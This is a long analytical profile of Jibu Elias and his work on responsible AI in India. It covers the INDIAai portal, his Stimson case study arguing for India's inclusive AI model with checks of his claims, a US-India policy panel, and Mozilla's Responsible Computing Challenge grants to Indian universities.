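# Jibu Elias on responsible AI and India's AI ecosystem

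## Elias's career and the INDIAai portal

Jibu Elias is an Indian researcher and writer on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). For five years he headed research and content at INDIAai, the Indian government's web portal for AI news and resources. He now leads the Mozilla Foundation's Responsible Computing Challenge in India, which brings ethics into university computing courses. He wrote *The New Divide* (2026). His work has focused throughout on responsible AI, meaning AI that is fair, explainable and safe, with someone accountable for its effects. He often writes about the digital divide, the gap between people who can use digital technology and people who can't because they lack money, a connection, skills or support for their language.

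Elias came to this work from journalism. According to his OECD profile, he covered emerging technologies for PC Mag and the Times of India Group, and studied international relations at the London School of Economics, focusing on China-India relations. His ET Edge conference biography gives the degree as an MSc. He became a senior AI researcher at NASSCOM, the trade body of India's technology industry, and held that job alongside his INDIAai one in early 2023, according to his World AI Cannes Festival profile. His World Economic Forum profile lists both INDIAai and Mozilla as current, so he also combined those roles for a time. He is a Responsible AI Fellow at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

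Elias has done most of his committee work at the OECD, where he sat on an expert group on AI classification and risk and on the working party on AI governance. According to his Stimson Center biography, he contributed to the update of the OECD's AI principles. He was also a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AI and a founding editor of *AI and Ethics*, a Springer journal.

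### The policy he worked within

In the budget speech for 2018–19, India's finance minister told NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to set up a national programme on AI. Later in 2018, NITI Aayog published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper with the slogan #AIforAll, which it defined as "technology leadership in AI for achieving the greater good". This meant that the state should step in where AI could do a lot of social good but private firms had little reason to invest. Farming was the leading example, because the sector needs several layers of technology and coordination among many parties, and a company acting alone may not recover its costs. The other priorities were healthcare, education, smart cities and transport.

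NITI Aayog acknowledged that India was behind. It wanted to use a late mover's advantage by adapting technology from elsewhere to Indian needs while building up research at home, and then to offer the results to other developing countries. It listed the obstacles as limited expertise, poor access to data, high costs, weak privacy rules and too little collaboration. It also proposed ethics councils at the new research centres. It left out how any of this would be carried out and what it would cost, saying that wider consultation had to come first.

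The strategy quickly drew criticism from outside government. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, pointed out in its *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* that the strategy had nothing on AI for disabled people, although an earlier official task force had made that one of its ten domains. It also found nothing on defence, in a year when India was chairing the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. Despite the criticism, the government kept the slogan "AI for All". Years later, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, was still telling parliament that this was the government's approach.

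The other relevant background is digital public infrastructure, which means shared public digital systems on which others build services. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit identity number tied to biometric data, and the government uses it to send subsidies straight to bank accounts. UPI moves money instantly between accounts at different banks and handled 16.73 billion transactions in December 2024, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Mission (2024)*. DigiLocker stores official documents, and people booked Covid vaccinations through CoWIN. The appeal for AI policy is that a new service can use the existing identity and payment systems instead of building its own. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *India’s AI Advantage Starts in the Classroom, Not the Cloud*, Elias called AI "the next logical layer" on top of these systems.

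The government's INDIAai website, open since 2020, is easily confused with its IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.25 billion). PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists the programme's seven parts: computing power, home-grown models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for startups, and safety. The initial target was 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. By December 2025, the government's Press Information Bureau counted 38,000.

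### What the portal did

The finance minister, Piyush Goyal, announced the portal in the *Interim Budget 2019-2020* speech of 1 February 2019, promising that it would "be developed soon". Ravi Shankar Prasad, the IT minister, launched it sixteen months later, on 30 May 2020, and Shashi Kant Pandey wrote the official notice, *Shri Ravi Shankar Prasad, Honorable Union Minister launches National AI Portal*. The IT ministry and the IT industry had developed the site together. NASSCOM was to run it with the National e-Governance Division, which is part of a not-for-profit company that the ministry set up, as Drishti IAS's *National AI Portal* (2021) explains. Infosys, one of India's largest IT firms, was a "knowledge partner" by the first anniversary, according to Communications Today's *National AI Portal (INDIAai) celebrates its first anniversary*.

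It is harder to establish who paid for the portal, because neither the launch notice nor the second-anniversary release gives a budget or a split of the costs between the ministry and the trade body.

The portal was planned as a one-stop site with articles, research reports and case studies, plus directories of startups, investors, companies and courses. According to Journals of India, it was meant for entrepreneurs, students, professionals, academics "and everyone else". The government started Responsible AI for Youth, a programme to teach school-age students about AI, on the day the portal launched. Later work included a handbook on responsible AI for startups, a survey of startups on the same subject, a report on patents, and a free booklet on the basics called *AI for Everyone*. In February 2023 the portal held a round table on generative AI, ethics and intellectual property.

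GKToday's *National AI Portal* (2021) says the portal produced more than 550 articles, 34 podcasts and 10 webinars in its first year and listed over 250 startups in its directory. A year later, Indian Bureaucracy's *National AI Portal celebrates its 2nd Anniversary* reported 1,151 articles, 701 news stories, 98 reports, 95 case studies and 213 videos. The portal thus produced roughly 600 articles a year, which is a lot for a government website. The startup directory barely grew, reaching 281.

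The portal's audience was smaller than its output might suggest. According to the same release, it had a little over 450,000 users and 1.2 million page views in two years, or fewer than three pages per user. That averages at most about 530 views per published item, and the true figure is lower because the total includes the home page and the directories. These numbers are respectable for a specialist publication but far short of "everyone else" in a country of 1.4 billion people. It is also hard to tell from page counts whether the readers were people on the wrong side of the digital divide or professionals who were online anyway.

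Elias worked on the portal's research and content. If his title had its usual meaning, the articles, reports and videos largely reflect his department's work. Users also contributed material, accounting for 15% of submissions according to Digital India's *Design, Development, and Deployment of National AI Portal (INDIAai)*.

### Founder, co-creator or architect

Elias's biographies disagree about how large a role he had in creating INDIAai. Mozilla's *Jibu Elias* says he "founded" the portal, and the literary agency Siyahi's *Jibu Elias* calls him its creator. The OECD profile calls him "Chief Architect", while the Stimson Center more cautiously calls him "one of the chief architects". ET Edge makes the largest claim, that he co-created India AI in 2018 and that it "grew into India's National AI Mission".

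Official records do not settle what part Elias played in creating the portal. The launch notice and the second-anniversary release name ministers, officials and the president of NASSCOM, but not Elias. The omission is weak evidence against a leading role, since such notices seldom credit staff. Stimson lists him as head of content and research for five years, and a case study from early 2025 already calls him the "previous" holder of the post. If the five years are accurate, he had started by February 2020 at the latest, at least three months before the portal opened. He was very probably there while it was being built, and if so, "one of the chief architects" is a fair description. "Founder" is harder to defend, because the portal was a joint project of a ministry and a trade body, and a finance minister had announced it in parliament.

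The 2018 date is also a problem because Goyal was still speaking of the portal in the future tense in February 2019. Whatever existed in 2018 was at most a plan. Elias may have worked on such a plan at NASSCOM, which NITI Aayog thanks for its input to the 2018 strategy, but he is not among the individuals listed in the acknowledgements.

The order of events suggests that the portal did not grow into the Mission. The national programme on AI dates to the 2018–19 budget speech, before the portal was announced, and Goyal's speech a year later presents the portal as one item within that programme. The cabinet's 2024 announcement of the Mission does not mention the portal. In *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, his later case study for Stimson, Elias traces the Mission to the 2018 strategy and does not mention the portal either.

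The Mission probably inherited its name, and some public familiarity with it, from the website Elias worked on, though its budget and design came from elsewhere. IndiaAI, the division that runs the Mission, belongs to the same state-owned company as the division that ran the portal with NASSCOM. The name had also begun to spread before 2024. Frankfurt School's *Jibu Elias* describes INDIAai as "The National Program on AI", and by 2023 an expert group was advising the IT ministry under the title "India AI".

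### What he argued in these years

On 30 January 2023 the OECD posted "AI for All", a video by Elias of just under four minutes on how India's approach to AI differed from its rivals'. An article with the same title on the OECD's site repeats the video's summary almost word for word. Elias contributed to the OECD's AI blog, so he probably wrote the article too, though his profile credits him only with the video.

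The article argues that digital public infrastructure such as Aadhaar and UPI, along with cheap mobile data, had brought a very large population within reach of digital services. AI could now extend scarce expertise to the same people, because software scales in a way that doctors and agronomists do not. The examples are mostly small and practical. In Tamil Nadu, where eye specialists are in short supply, a state app called e-Paarvai detects cataracts. Another, Uzhavan, lets a farmer photograph a diseased crop and get advice by text message in Tamil. The article also argues that a service that works only in English or Hindi shuts out much of the country, and points to Bhashini, the government's programme of translation and speech tools. It concludes that the United States and China were in an "arms race" while India had consciously chosen inclusion.

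The examples make the idea plausible, but they come without results, such as how many cataracts e-Paarvai caught or missed, or how many harvests were saved. The contrast with the arms race is also less clear than it looks, because the article itself cites India's world ranking in research papers and patents, and quotes the prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanting India to become "the global hub of AI". NITI Aayog had said in 2018 that it wanted leadership as well as inclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, later argued that "AI for All" needed a separate strategy for competitiveness, which suggests that the slogan had not done enough for competitiveness on its own.

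Mozilla's profile highlights two other articles by Elias, one on the role of governments in using AI for social progress and the other on why a global ethics of AI needs more than abstract debate. It describes both as being about AI in the service of justice and equity. At the time, he was also teaching on an AI ethics course from New York University and the Technical University of Munich, covering the role of culture and eastern perspectives. By July 2024 he was writing about education. In an opinion piece for the broadcaster NDTV, Elias (2024) argued that knowing how to code was no longer enough, and that employers would want deep knowledge of a field and an interdisciplinary approach.

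### How critical could the portal be?

INDIAai belonged to both the ministry that makes India's AI policy and the association that represents the companies selling AI, so Elias worked for both. The OECD's list of experts put him under "Government". ET Edge more recently described him as an "independent" voice, which does not fit this period well.

That arrangement leaves plenty of room for general criticism. The portal could explain algorithmic bias, tell startups how to test for it, and invite outside academics to argue about copyright. It would have been much harder to report that a particular ministry's system was failing the people it served, or that a NASSCOM member's product was discriminating against them. The government was open about what it wanted from the site, which it praised in the second-anniversary release for "evangelising and nurturing the AI ecosystem". These limits are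 inferred from who owned the portal, as no case has come to light of the ministry or NASSCOM blocking an article.

The OECD article omits information that an independent reviewer would want. One of its success stories is a system in Telangana that checks pensioners' identity by matching photographs of their faces. A pensioner whom the software wrongly rejects could miss a payment, but the article doesn't cover how often this happens or how to appeal. It also praises a crowd-monitoring tool that the Telangana police used at a cricket match and a festival, without discussing surveillance.

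Ownership may not be the whole explanation, though. Koley and Elias (2025), in *Gaining insights into transformative technologies and their social integration*, wrote about India for the International Science Council, which has no stake in the portal. infoDOCKET's *Preparing National Research Ecosystems for AI* (2024) dates the first edition of the council's report to March 2024, and the chapter's web references were accessed that February, so Elias was either still at INDIAai or had recently left. He and Moumita Koley, a science policy researcher, raise two problems, poor coordination among the new research centres and a lack of public-private partnerships, and add that both "are currently being addressed". They list the 2018 strategy's five priority sectors and describe its plans for research centres, ethics councils and a data marketplace, but omit the gaps on disability and defence that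 the Centre for Internet and Society had found in the strategy six years earlier. Elias may have been cautious out of habit or because of his job, but it is at least as likely that he thought the policy was broadly right.

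## His case for India's model of inclusive AI

Elias made his fullest case for India's approach in *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, his case study for the Stimson Center. The title means society, government and market, which he thinks must work together if AI is to serve the public. He almost certainly published it in September 2025. The center lists its technology publications from newest to oldest, and the study falls between two articles dated 3 and 25 September in the center's *Cybersecurity in the Indo-Pacific*.

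Elias notes that by 2020 India ranked eighth in the world for AI patent filings and third for academic publications, yet little of this work became services that large numbers of people used. He blames this on government, industry, universities and civil society working separately, with no shared infrastructure or coordinated rules. He wants the state to provide the expensive basics (data, language tools and computing power) once, so that everyone can build on them. He believes India has begun to do this through the IndiaAI Mission and related programmes, and that the result can be a "blueprint for inclusive and ethical AI governance worldwide".

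Fragmentation is a reasonable explanation but probably an incomplete one. A hospital may ignore a good diagnostic tool because it can't afford it, or because nobody has shown that the tool works on its patients, and a shared dataset fixes only part of that. Elias is also inconsistent about how far India has come with the three-party model, which makes more sense as a goal than as a description. He first says the country has already moved to a unified model, but later lists "fragmented collaboration among government, academia, and industry" among the problems holding it back.

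Society has the least developed role of the three parties in his account. The government provides funding and companies build services, while the public mostly uses them or contributes data. Elias wants designers to take feedback from user groups, such as visually impaired people, but he doesn't propose giving any group the power to stop or contest a system that harms its members.

### What the shared resources provide

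The government launched Bhashini's translation and speech tools in 2022. They cover at least 22 Indian languages and use over 300 models. Developers use them through APIs, which let one program use another's functions. A small company that wants farmers to be able to ask about crop prices in Odia therefore doesn't have to train its own speech software. Its app can send a recording to Bhashini, get text back, have that text translated, and later turn the answer into spoken Odia. Rajasthan's Pehchan registration app uses Bhashini, as does a shopping assistant on ONDC, a government-backed network for online commerce.

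Errors add up in a chain like this. If speech recognition and translation each handled nine requests in ten correctly, and their mistakes were independent, both steps would be correct for only about eight requests in ten. Elias gives the number of languages and models but no error rates. Good results in Hindi wouldn't guarantee good results in a language with few recordings to train on.

AI Kosh, a data repository that opened in March 2025, is meant to ease another shortage, that of Indian data. A health or farming model trained on foreign data may fail on Indian patients or Indian soil, and a startup can seldom collect national data itself. AI Kosh offers over 360 datasets and pre-trained models, covering languages, health, satellite images, pollution, the census and agriculture. Public institutions and ministries supply the material, which excludes personal data. Elias says this tackles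 dataset bias. It should help, but official data also has gaps, such as hospital records that omit people who never reached a public hospital.

The AI4Bharat team at IIT Madras, an engineering university, publishes open-source models and datasets for neglected Indian languages and is extending the datasets to tribal dialects. Elias writes that tribal and rural populations "now benefit" from AI tools for healthcare and public services, but he does not say how many people benefit or which tools they use.

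The most ambitious project is a home-grown foundation model, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many tasks. In early 2025 the government chose a startup, Sarvam AI, to build one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. Three more companies joined in May, including Soket AI Labs, which planned an open-source model with 120 billion parameters. Elias says Sarvam's model is designed for low-resource devices, which is hard to reconcile with its size. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and even at half a byte each they need 35 gigabytes, far more memory than a cheap phone has. Most people would have to use a much smaller version or reach the full model over the internet, so the full model doesn't solve the problem of poor connections.

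The subsidised chips matter most to small teams. By mid-2025, Elias reports, the Mission had over 34,000 graphics processors available at ₹67 an hour each. A university group that rents eight of them for a week pays ₹90,048, about $1,050 at his exchange rate. That's enough computing to adapt a modest existing model to a new language or task. Training a large national model from scratch on 4,096 chips would cost about ₹6.6 million, or roughly $77,000, a day at the same rate. It would also tie up about an eighth of the pool, enough to give around 500 groups eight chips each.

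The chips arrived, but Sarvam's models took longer. In January 2026 Sunayna Dabas, a diplomat at the Indian embassy in Washington, said at the Stimson Center's online panel *Democratizing AI* (2026) that the models were still in training. She said they would handle speech and text in 22 Indian languages and the six official UN languages. The sizes had changed by the New Delhi AI summit in February, where Sarvam presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The effect on users is harder to judge, because counts of chips, datasets and models don't show how many people got a service they had lacked.

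### Three claims checked

The most striking statistic Elias uses to support his argument is that India's AI workforce is "2.8 times more skilled in AI than the global average". He takes the number from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, and it is based on LinkedIn profiles. For each occupation, LinkedIn's analysts take the 50 most prominent skills and work out what share are AI skills, so engineers with four AI skills among their 50 would have a rate of 8%. India's figure means that AI skills featured in Indian members' profiles 2.8 times as much as the global average for the same occupations, not that those members were 2.8 times as skilled.

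Nobody tested those members, who may have listed a skill after a weekend course or ten years of research. In its section on hiring, Stanford HAI also urges particular caution about India because LinkedIn covers so little of the country's labour force. Another table in the same report puts the share of LinkedIn members who work in AI or list AI skills at 0.42% in India, 1.13% in Israel and 0.88% in Singapore, although India's share had grown the fastest since 2016 among the countries shown.

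India came second to the United States on the profile measure in the 2025 edition, according to *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention*, and led again at 3.0 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The 2026 figure was 3.1 for Indian men and 1.9 for Indian women. India's net loss of AI specialists to other countries doubled between the 2024 and 2025 editions, from 0.76 to 1.55 per 10,000 LinkedIn members. Elias is therefore right that Indians list AI skills unusually often, but the data don't show that they are "more skilled". He concedes later in the study that India has a "significant talent gap", and the Carnegie Endowment also counted talent, data and research among the country's gaps.

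Elias also cites a projection that AI would add $450–500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. He published it with only a few months of 2025 left, when some measure of what AI had actually added would have been more useful. The size of the projection also looks doubtful, since it would be 11–12.5% of India's GDP, which Dabas put at $4 trillion in January 2026. The projection fits better with the $5 trillion economy that the government was hoping for, which Elias mentions in the same sentence, and is best read as an estimate of potential.

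The claim about audits matters more for responsible AI. Elias writes that regular audits to reduce algorithmic discrimination are "mandated in the IndiaAI Mission". But elsewhere in the study he says the safety programme supports research into risk, fairness and transparency tools, and funding research doesn't oblige anyone to use the results. He also lists regular ethical audits among the things India still needs. He describes no rule that specifies which systems need an audit, who carries it out and what happens when a system fails, as a real mandate would. The claim is probably wrong, or at best true of some publicly funded projects.

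His example of explainability, SUPACE, has a similar problem. The tool helps India's Supreme Court with background research and case summaries, which may save time but doesn't show how an AI system reached its answer.

### Microsoft and the fellowship

Elias wrote the study as a fellow in a programme that the Stimson Center has run with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI since 2023. Stimson says that Microsoft supports the programme and that fellows receive a stipend, and it lists two Microsoft employees as implementation partners. An editor's note at the top of the study discloses the partnership.

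Elias mentions Microsoft's work five times in a fairly short text, always favourably. He praises its projects with RailTel, a state-owned telecoms company, and Apollo Hospitals, its cloud computing, and its goal of training 10 million people in AI by 2030. He gives no results for any of them, and a commercial cloud is "shared infrastructure" only for people who can pay for it. The praise may well be sincere, but much of his case that companies are serving public priorities rests on these examples, and they need supporting evidence from someone outside the partnership.

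### Light-touch regulation

Elias defends the government's "light-touch, innovation-friendly" approach, which governs AI mainly through existing law, guidance and voluntary measures instead of a dedicated AI law. He points to three safeguards: the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, the Mission's safety research, and an AI Safety Institute dating from 2025. The approach is defensible because rules written for today's systems can become outdated, and a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than the startups that Bhashini and AI Kosh are supposed to help.

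The IT ministry took much the same position in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025. It decided against a separate AI law for the time being, relying instead on existing laws and voluntary commitments. Elias had described the direction of policy correctly, but his claim about mandatory audits is even less likely to be true under a mostly voluntary system.

Light-touch regulation protects people only if the existing law is in force and fits the harm. Parliament passed the data protection Act in 2023, but companies' main duties under it had not taken effect when Elias published the study. The Act also covers only personal data, and a system can treat people unfairly without misusing their data. If Telangana's face-matching system rejected a genuine pensioner, a privacy law might not provide a quick way to have a person review the case.

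Besides weak coordination, Elias acknowledges low digital literacy, poor connectivity, algorithmic bias and the energy that data centres will need. He also sees a tension between attracting foreign investment and keeping data under Indian control. Low literacy and poor connectivity are the most serious gaps for a model he calls inclusive, because people need a working phone and a signal to benefit from cheap chips and free language tools. He recommends literacy programmes, wider internet access, audits and training, but doesn't say what they would cost or who should be responsible for them. He later called for regulation with much more urgency in *The New Divide*.

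### The panel on US-India cooperation

Elias was already more critical by the Stimson panel, an official event before the New Delhi summit. The panel took place on 27 January 2026, according to the Stimson Center, which published the transcript on 3 February. The other two panellists came from Microsoft Research and Mastercard.

Elias called cooperation between the United States and India over the past year "real, but uneven". He thought the two governments agreed on their goals and that the main obstacle was infrastructure. Even when money is available, companies wait for reliable electricity, land, network links and permits. He also said that export controls on sensitive chips create friction even between willing partners.

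The last obstacle he named was liability. AI systems give probable answers, and Indian companies and public bodies don't know who is accountable when one is wrong. Their procurement rules weren't designed for that question. If these buyers can't tell, the people affected by a wrong answer have little chance of finding out. His admission that buyers don't know is significant because he had defended light-touch regulation four months earlier, and that approach depends on existing law to settle who pays for a mistake.

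Much of the discussion concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Elias saw these as one of the most practical areas for cooperation. An Indian team could take an American model and spend its money on local languages and specialised uses instead of training one from scratch. It could also run the model on its own machines, so sensitive data didn't have to pass through a foreign company's system. He called this a "middle path on sovereignty".

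He also acknowledged drawbacks. Running such a model still takes a lot of computing power and good security. Responsibility moves to whoever adapts the model, so a startup has to test it, document it and explain its behaviour, which many Indian firms are still learning to do. And if India only builds on foreign models, without its own research and testing capacity, it becomes dependent on them. He thought this was one reason Sarvam and Soket were building Indian models.

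Elias argued that the two countries need "interoperability of expectations" rather than identical laws, so that if Sarvam builds on an American model, both sides understand how its developer tested it for safety, what its limits are and how to monitor it. He suggested shared safety tests for open-weight models, standard disclosure forms and regular contact between the two countries' safety institutes. He also wanted agreed practices for reporting incidents and tracking model versions. These proposals are more concrete than anything on oversight in the study, though they would depend on companies choosing to take part unless a regulator or a large buyer required it.

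He applied similar reasoning to ethics. Countries can agree on values such as fairness and human oversight but use different means to achieve them, and the risks in policing or credit differ from those in education. His example was privacy, a concept he said he hardly knew growing up in an extended family. His cultural point is fair but limited, because sharing a room with relatives is very different from having a company or the police keep a file on you.

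### Can other countries copy it?

India had a good opportunity to promote its model in February 2026, when it became the first country in the Global South to host the international AI summit. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a focus on the extreme risks of advanced AI. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the focus had moved to adoption and development by the New Delhi summit. Elias's themes were close to the centre of the agenda there. The final declaration included a charter on sharing AI resources, and a platform called MAITRI is meant to help countries avoid starting from scratch. The podcast Interpreting India linked both to India's own experience.

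That interest in the shared resources doesn't mean other governments want India's whole approach. *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS*, a Geneva Graduate Institute paper, used interviews with 20 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore to examine whether such countries were pursuing a common "Third Way" in AI policy. It found that each followed its own national priorities. Open language tools are probably the easiest part to borrow. A smaller country would struggle to match a $1.25 billion programme, a very large pool of engineers, and identity and payment systems that already reach most of the population.

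Elias himself made a more modest claim when someone at the panel asked about copyright. India was considering a compulsory licence under which AI companies would pay for the creative work used to train their models, with fees based on their global revenue. He stressed that this was still a consultation and that he didn't expect India to present it as a model for everyone. He summed up India's general approach to AI as "principles first, experimentation second, then lock-in later, if at all".

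## Teaching responsible computing in Indian universities

At the Stimson panel, Elias said that Indian firms adapting open-weight models had to test and document them, and that many were still learning how. At the Mozilla Foundation, he works on educating the people who will do that testing. The foundation, a non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, launched its Responsible Computing Challenge in the United States in 2018 and later expanded it to Kenya, India and South Africa. By July 2023, Elias was the contact for Indian applicants.

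The programme pays teachers to change what computing students learn. Universities propose ways to bring ethics, law or social science into their courses, and a committee of outside academics and technology professionals chooses the winners. The winners write the material, test it on students and share it with other universities. Mozilla prefers to put ethics inside ordinary computing courses, so that students consider a social question while learning the technique that raises it. At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, beginners studied fair algorithms by working out how to divide a cake, and unfair ones through a biased auction.

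Mozilla awarded $3.5 million to American universities between 2018 and 2021, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge*. When the first winners met in November 2022, the foundation credited them with more than 100 classes and 15,000 students. A year later, Mozilla Foundation (2023) gave the same figures for the United States and Kenya together, so they are best read as covering only the American universities. They are also rough, since the 2022 summary gives 20,000 students for the University of California, Berkeley, alone. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Education* now lists 26,385 students for the first American group and 2,847 for Kenya.

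### The problem in India

Before inviting Indian applications, Mozilla had the research group Digital Futures Lab look at what computing students in India were learning. The researchers began their twelve-week study, *Landscape Analysis Responsible Computing in India* (2022), by building a database of 100 campuses with undergraduate computing degrees. They also interviewed 15 professors and five placement officers, who help students find jobs. The work fell during the summer break, when students and teachers were hard to reach.

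The researchers found very few relevant courses, most of them electives for graduate students at elite institutes. The handful on AI ethics mostly treated fairness as a technical problem, and elsewhere "ethics" usually meant professional conduct.

Students had little reason to ask for more teaching on responsible computing, because they chose courses that would help them get a job. Most jobs were in service roles, for which employers trained recruits in batches and didn't look for knowledge of the subject. Teachers doubted that students would enrol, or thought they would do so for easy marks. Some teachers also feared "ethics washing", in which a course reduces a social problem to adjusting an algorithm. The findings about students' motives come largely from their teachers, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of students would have been.

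Digital Futures Lab advised Mozilla to focus on elite institutes, where teachers can design their own courses, and to fund electives, which are easier to add than compulsory courses. It also suggested promoting the idea through the government's INDIAai portal. Mozilla later chose the portal's head of research to lead the programme in India.

### The nine universities

Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla’s Responsible Computing Challenge Opens Applications in India* (2022), a notice that actually dates from July 2023, announced $250,000 for at least ten institutions. The nine judges included an IBM engineer, a law school dean and a researcher who studies the Delhi police's use of facial recognition. They picked nine of the 43 applications. Each winner would get $25,000, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India* (2024).

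The winners had very different plans:

- Digital University Kerala would add modules on responsible language technology to its existing course on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.
- The Indian Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Kottayam planned a course on the fairness and accountability of algorithms, taught from a sociological perspective.
- CHRIST University in Bengaluru would bring ethics into the English classes that its computing students take.
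- The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Guwahati would use sound recordings from north-east India to teach environmental awareness.
- Marian College in Kerala proposed a certificate in digital access for disabled people.

Digital University Kerala and CHRIST had the best solution to the enrolment problem, because their students would learn the material in a course they were already taking. A separate course like Kottayam's has to attract students unless the institute makes it compulsory. The Mozilla Foundation has since become stricter about this in the United States, where its 2026 call for applications, *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity*, excludes standalone ethics courses.

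Only four of the nine winners belong to the groups of national institutes that Digital Futures Lab counted as elite. Choosing winners from outside the elite groups has some merit, since those groups admit only about 5,000 computing students a year. But it also makes lasting change harder, because many ordinary colleges teach a syllabus that a parent university revises every few years.

The grants were small. Digital Futures Lab had suggested $20,000–25,000, based on 60 days of a teacher's time at $375 a day, and warned that universities typically keep 30% of the fee. If a university kept 30% of a $25,000 grant, the remaining $17,500 would buy about 47 days, which is enough to prepare a course but leaves little time for evaluating it. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Announces 15 New Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees in the US* (2023) describes a round in which 15 American projects shared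 $2,225,000, or about $148,000 each.

In October 2024 Elias convened the programme's first global conference, at Kottayam in Kerala. The Mozilla Foundation counted over 100 participants, including officials, students and grant winners from India, Kenya and the United States. They showed each other their projects, and the organisers held a session for student feedback. The conference met a need, because Digital Futures Lab had found that the few Indian academics interested in the subject tended to work alone and struggled to convince sceptical colleagues.

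### After USAID

USAID, the US foreign aid agency, funded the Indian programme and was a partner in the Kottayam conference. Five months later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that USAID's work with Mozilla was among the projects cancelled as the Trump administration dismantled the agency. Steven Azeka, who leads the challenge, said the cuts put $1.8 million at risk and that he was looking for other ways to sustain the challenge in Kenya, India and South Africa. It is unclear how much of that sum was for India, or whether the nine universities had received all their money by then.

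India has not had a second cohort. The Mozilla Foundation lists new cohorts in South Africa for 2025 and in the United States for 2026, the second with money from the Mellon Foundation, an American charity. The 2026 grants were open only to American institutions and went up to $125,000 each, five times the Indian amount.

The network of teachers has continued since the grants ended, and Elias is still Mozilla's fellow for India. The Indian programme met in Kochi to discuss responsible AI in higher education shortly before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, according to *Updates*, a log kept by Mungra, a co-founder of the technology non-profit SimPPL. Mungra led a session there with B. Spoorthi, who held the grant at the National Institute of Technology in Warangal.

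### Elias on the classroom and sovereignty

Elias believes India shouldn't try to compete on computing power or capital alone. He told MIT Sloan Management Review that its strength is the ability to build at scale "with integrity and impact", citing the country's digital public infrastructure as proof. If he is right, India most needs engineers who pick problems that matter and understand the people their systems will affect, and universities are the obvious place to train them. He had argued similarly in his NDTV article that coding skill alone would no longer satisfy employers. Digital Futures Lab's interviews suggest that in 2022 employers weren't yet asking for responsible computing skills.

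He also called digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on, "essential". He said that for the programme this meant using open-source tools, working with other countries in the Global South and teaching students "to question why certain technologies dominate". An engineer who has considered this question may notice when a hospital or a ministry is becoming dependent on a single foreign supplier.

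A decision in Washington cut off USAID's support for teaching in Kerala and Assam, which illustrates his point well. The funding is also awkward for him, because an American foundation was running the programme with American government money, and insiders told Bloomberg Law that much of USAID's AI work was meant to offer a more benign alternative to Chinese technology. Students who learned to ask why certain technologies dominate could reasonably have asked who was funding their course. Training can also secure only limited sovereignty while India loses more AI specialists to other countries than it gains.

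### WebEase and PhysioPlay

In the same interview, Elias cited four student projects as examples of what the programme stands for. One, WebEase, helps people with dyslexia or poor eyesight read websites. The Mozilla Foundation credits it to Jerit Baiju of Marian College and reports over 1.1 million loads since its launch in 2025.

WebEase is almost certainly Jerit-Baiju's *a11y-widget*, which is free for website owners. CSS Script's *Easy Website Accessibility with a11y-widget* (2025) lists features that match Elias's description, such as a dyslexia-friendly font, reading aloud and summaries. A site owner pastes in one line of code, which adds a button to the corner of each page. The button opens a panel where readers can enlarge the text, increase the contrast or have the page read aloud. Since the code loads with the page, the 1.1 million probably includes many visitors who never pressed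 the button.

Baiju also states that the widget automatically adds missing "alt text", the description a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image. A wrong description can be worse than none, because a blind reader may be unable to spot the mistake. Baiju doesn't explain how the widget composes these descriptions or mention any tests with disabled users. The FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, ordered the company accessiBe to pay $1 million over claims that its commercial plug-in could make any website meet accessibility guidelines. Baiju's claims are more modest, but they also need testing.

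The teaching at Marian College may well have influenced the choice of problem. Nisha Jose, who won the college's grant, works in its school of social work. Mozilla Foundation's *RCC Community Explores Equitable Digital Access in India* (2024) describes a conference on digital access that the college held in February 2024, where speakers discussed accessibility law and the need to consult disabled people when designing projects. A student at the college had a good chance of learning whom websites exclude. The code doesn't show whether Baiju also learned to check a remedy with the people it is meant to help.

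PhysioPlay is weaker evidence of ethics teaching. It came from SimPPL, which ran a student fellowship with the programme's support in 2024, according to Mungra in *Community*. A physiotherapy student questions a patient played by an AI system and works towards a diagnosis, which is useful practice for students who see few real patients. But the instructions in SimPPL's *PhysioPlay* cover installing the software and loading case studies, but not privacy or having a physiotherapist check the simulated patient's answers. Elias describes it as a WhatsApp tool, so it also relies on a dominant technology owned by Meta. WhatsApp may be the right choice, since students already have it, but he wants students to question such choices.

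A project from Kirinyaga University in Kenya is a clearer case because the students worked on the ethical problem itself. They made an animation about AI tools that fail to diagnose skin conditions on dark skin, and considered how to design a fairer system.

### Reach and results

The Mozilla Foundation says its programme has reached 1,843 students and 204 teachers and other staff in India. Azeka estimates that about 250,000 computing students graduate there each year, so the number of students reached is equivalent to 0.7% of one year's graduates. The $225,000 in grants comes to 90 cents per graduate, and a programme of this size could not be expected to change the profession directly.

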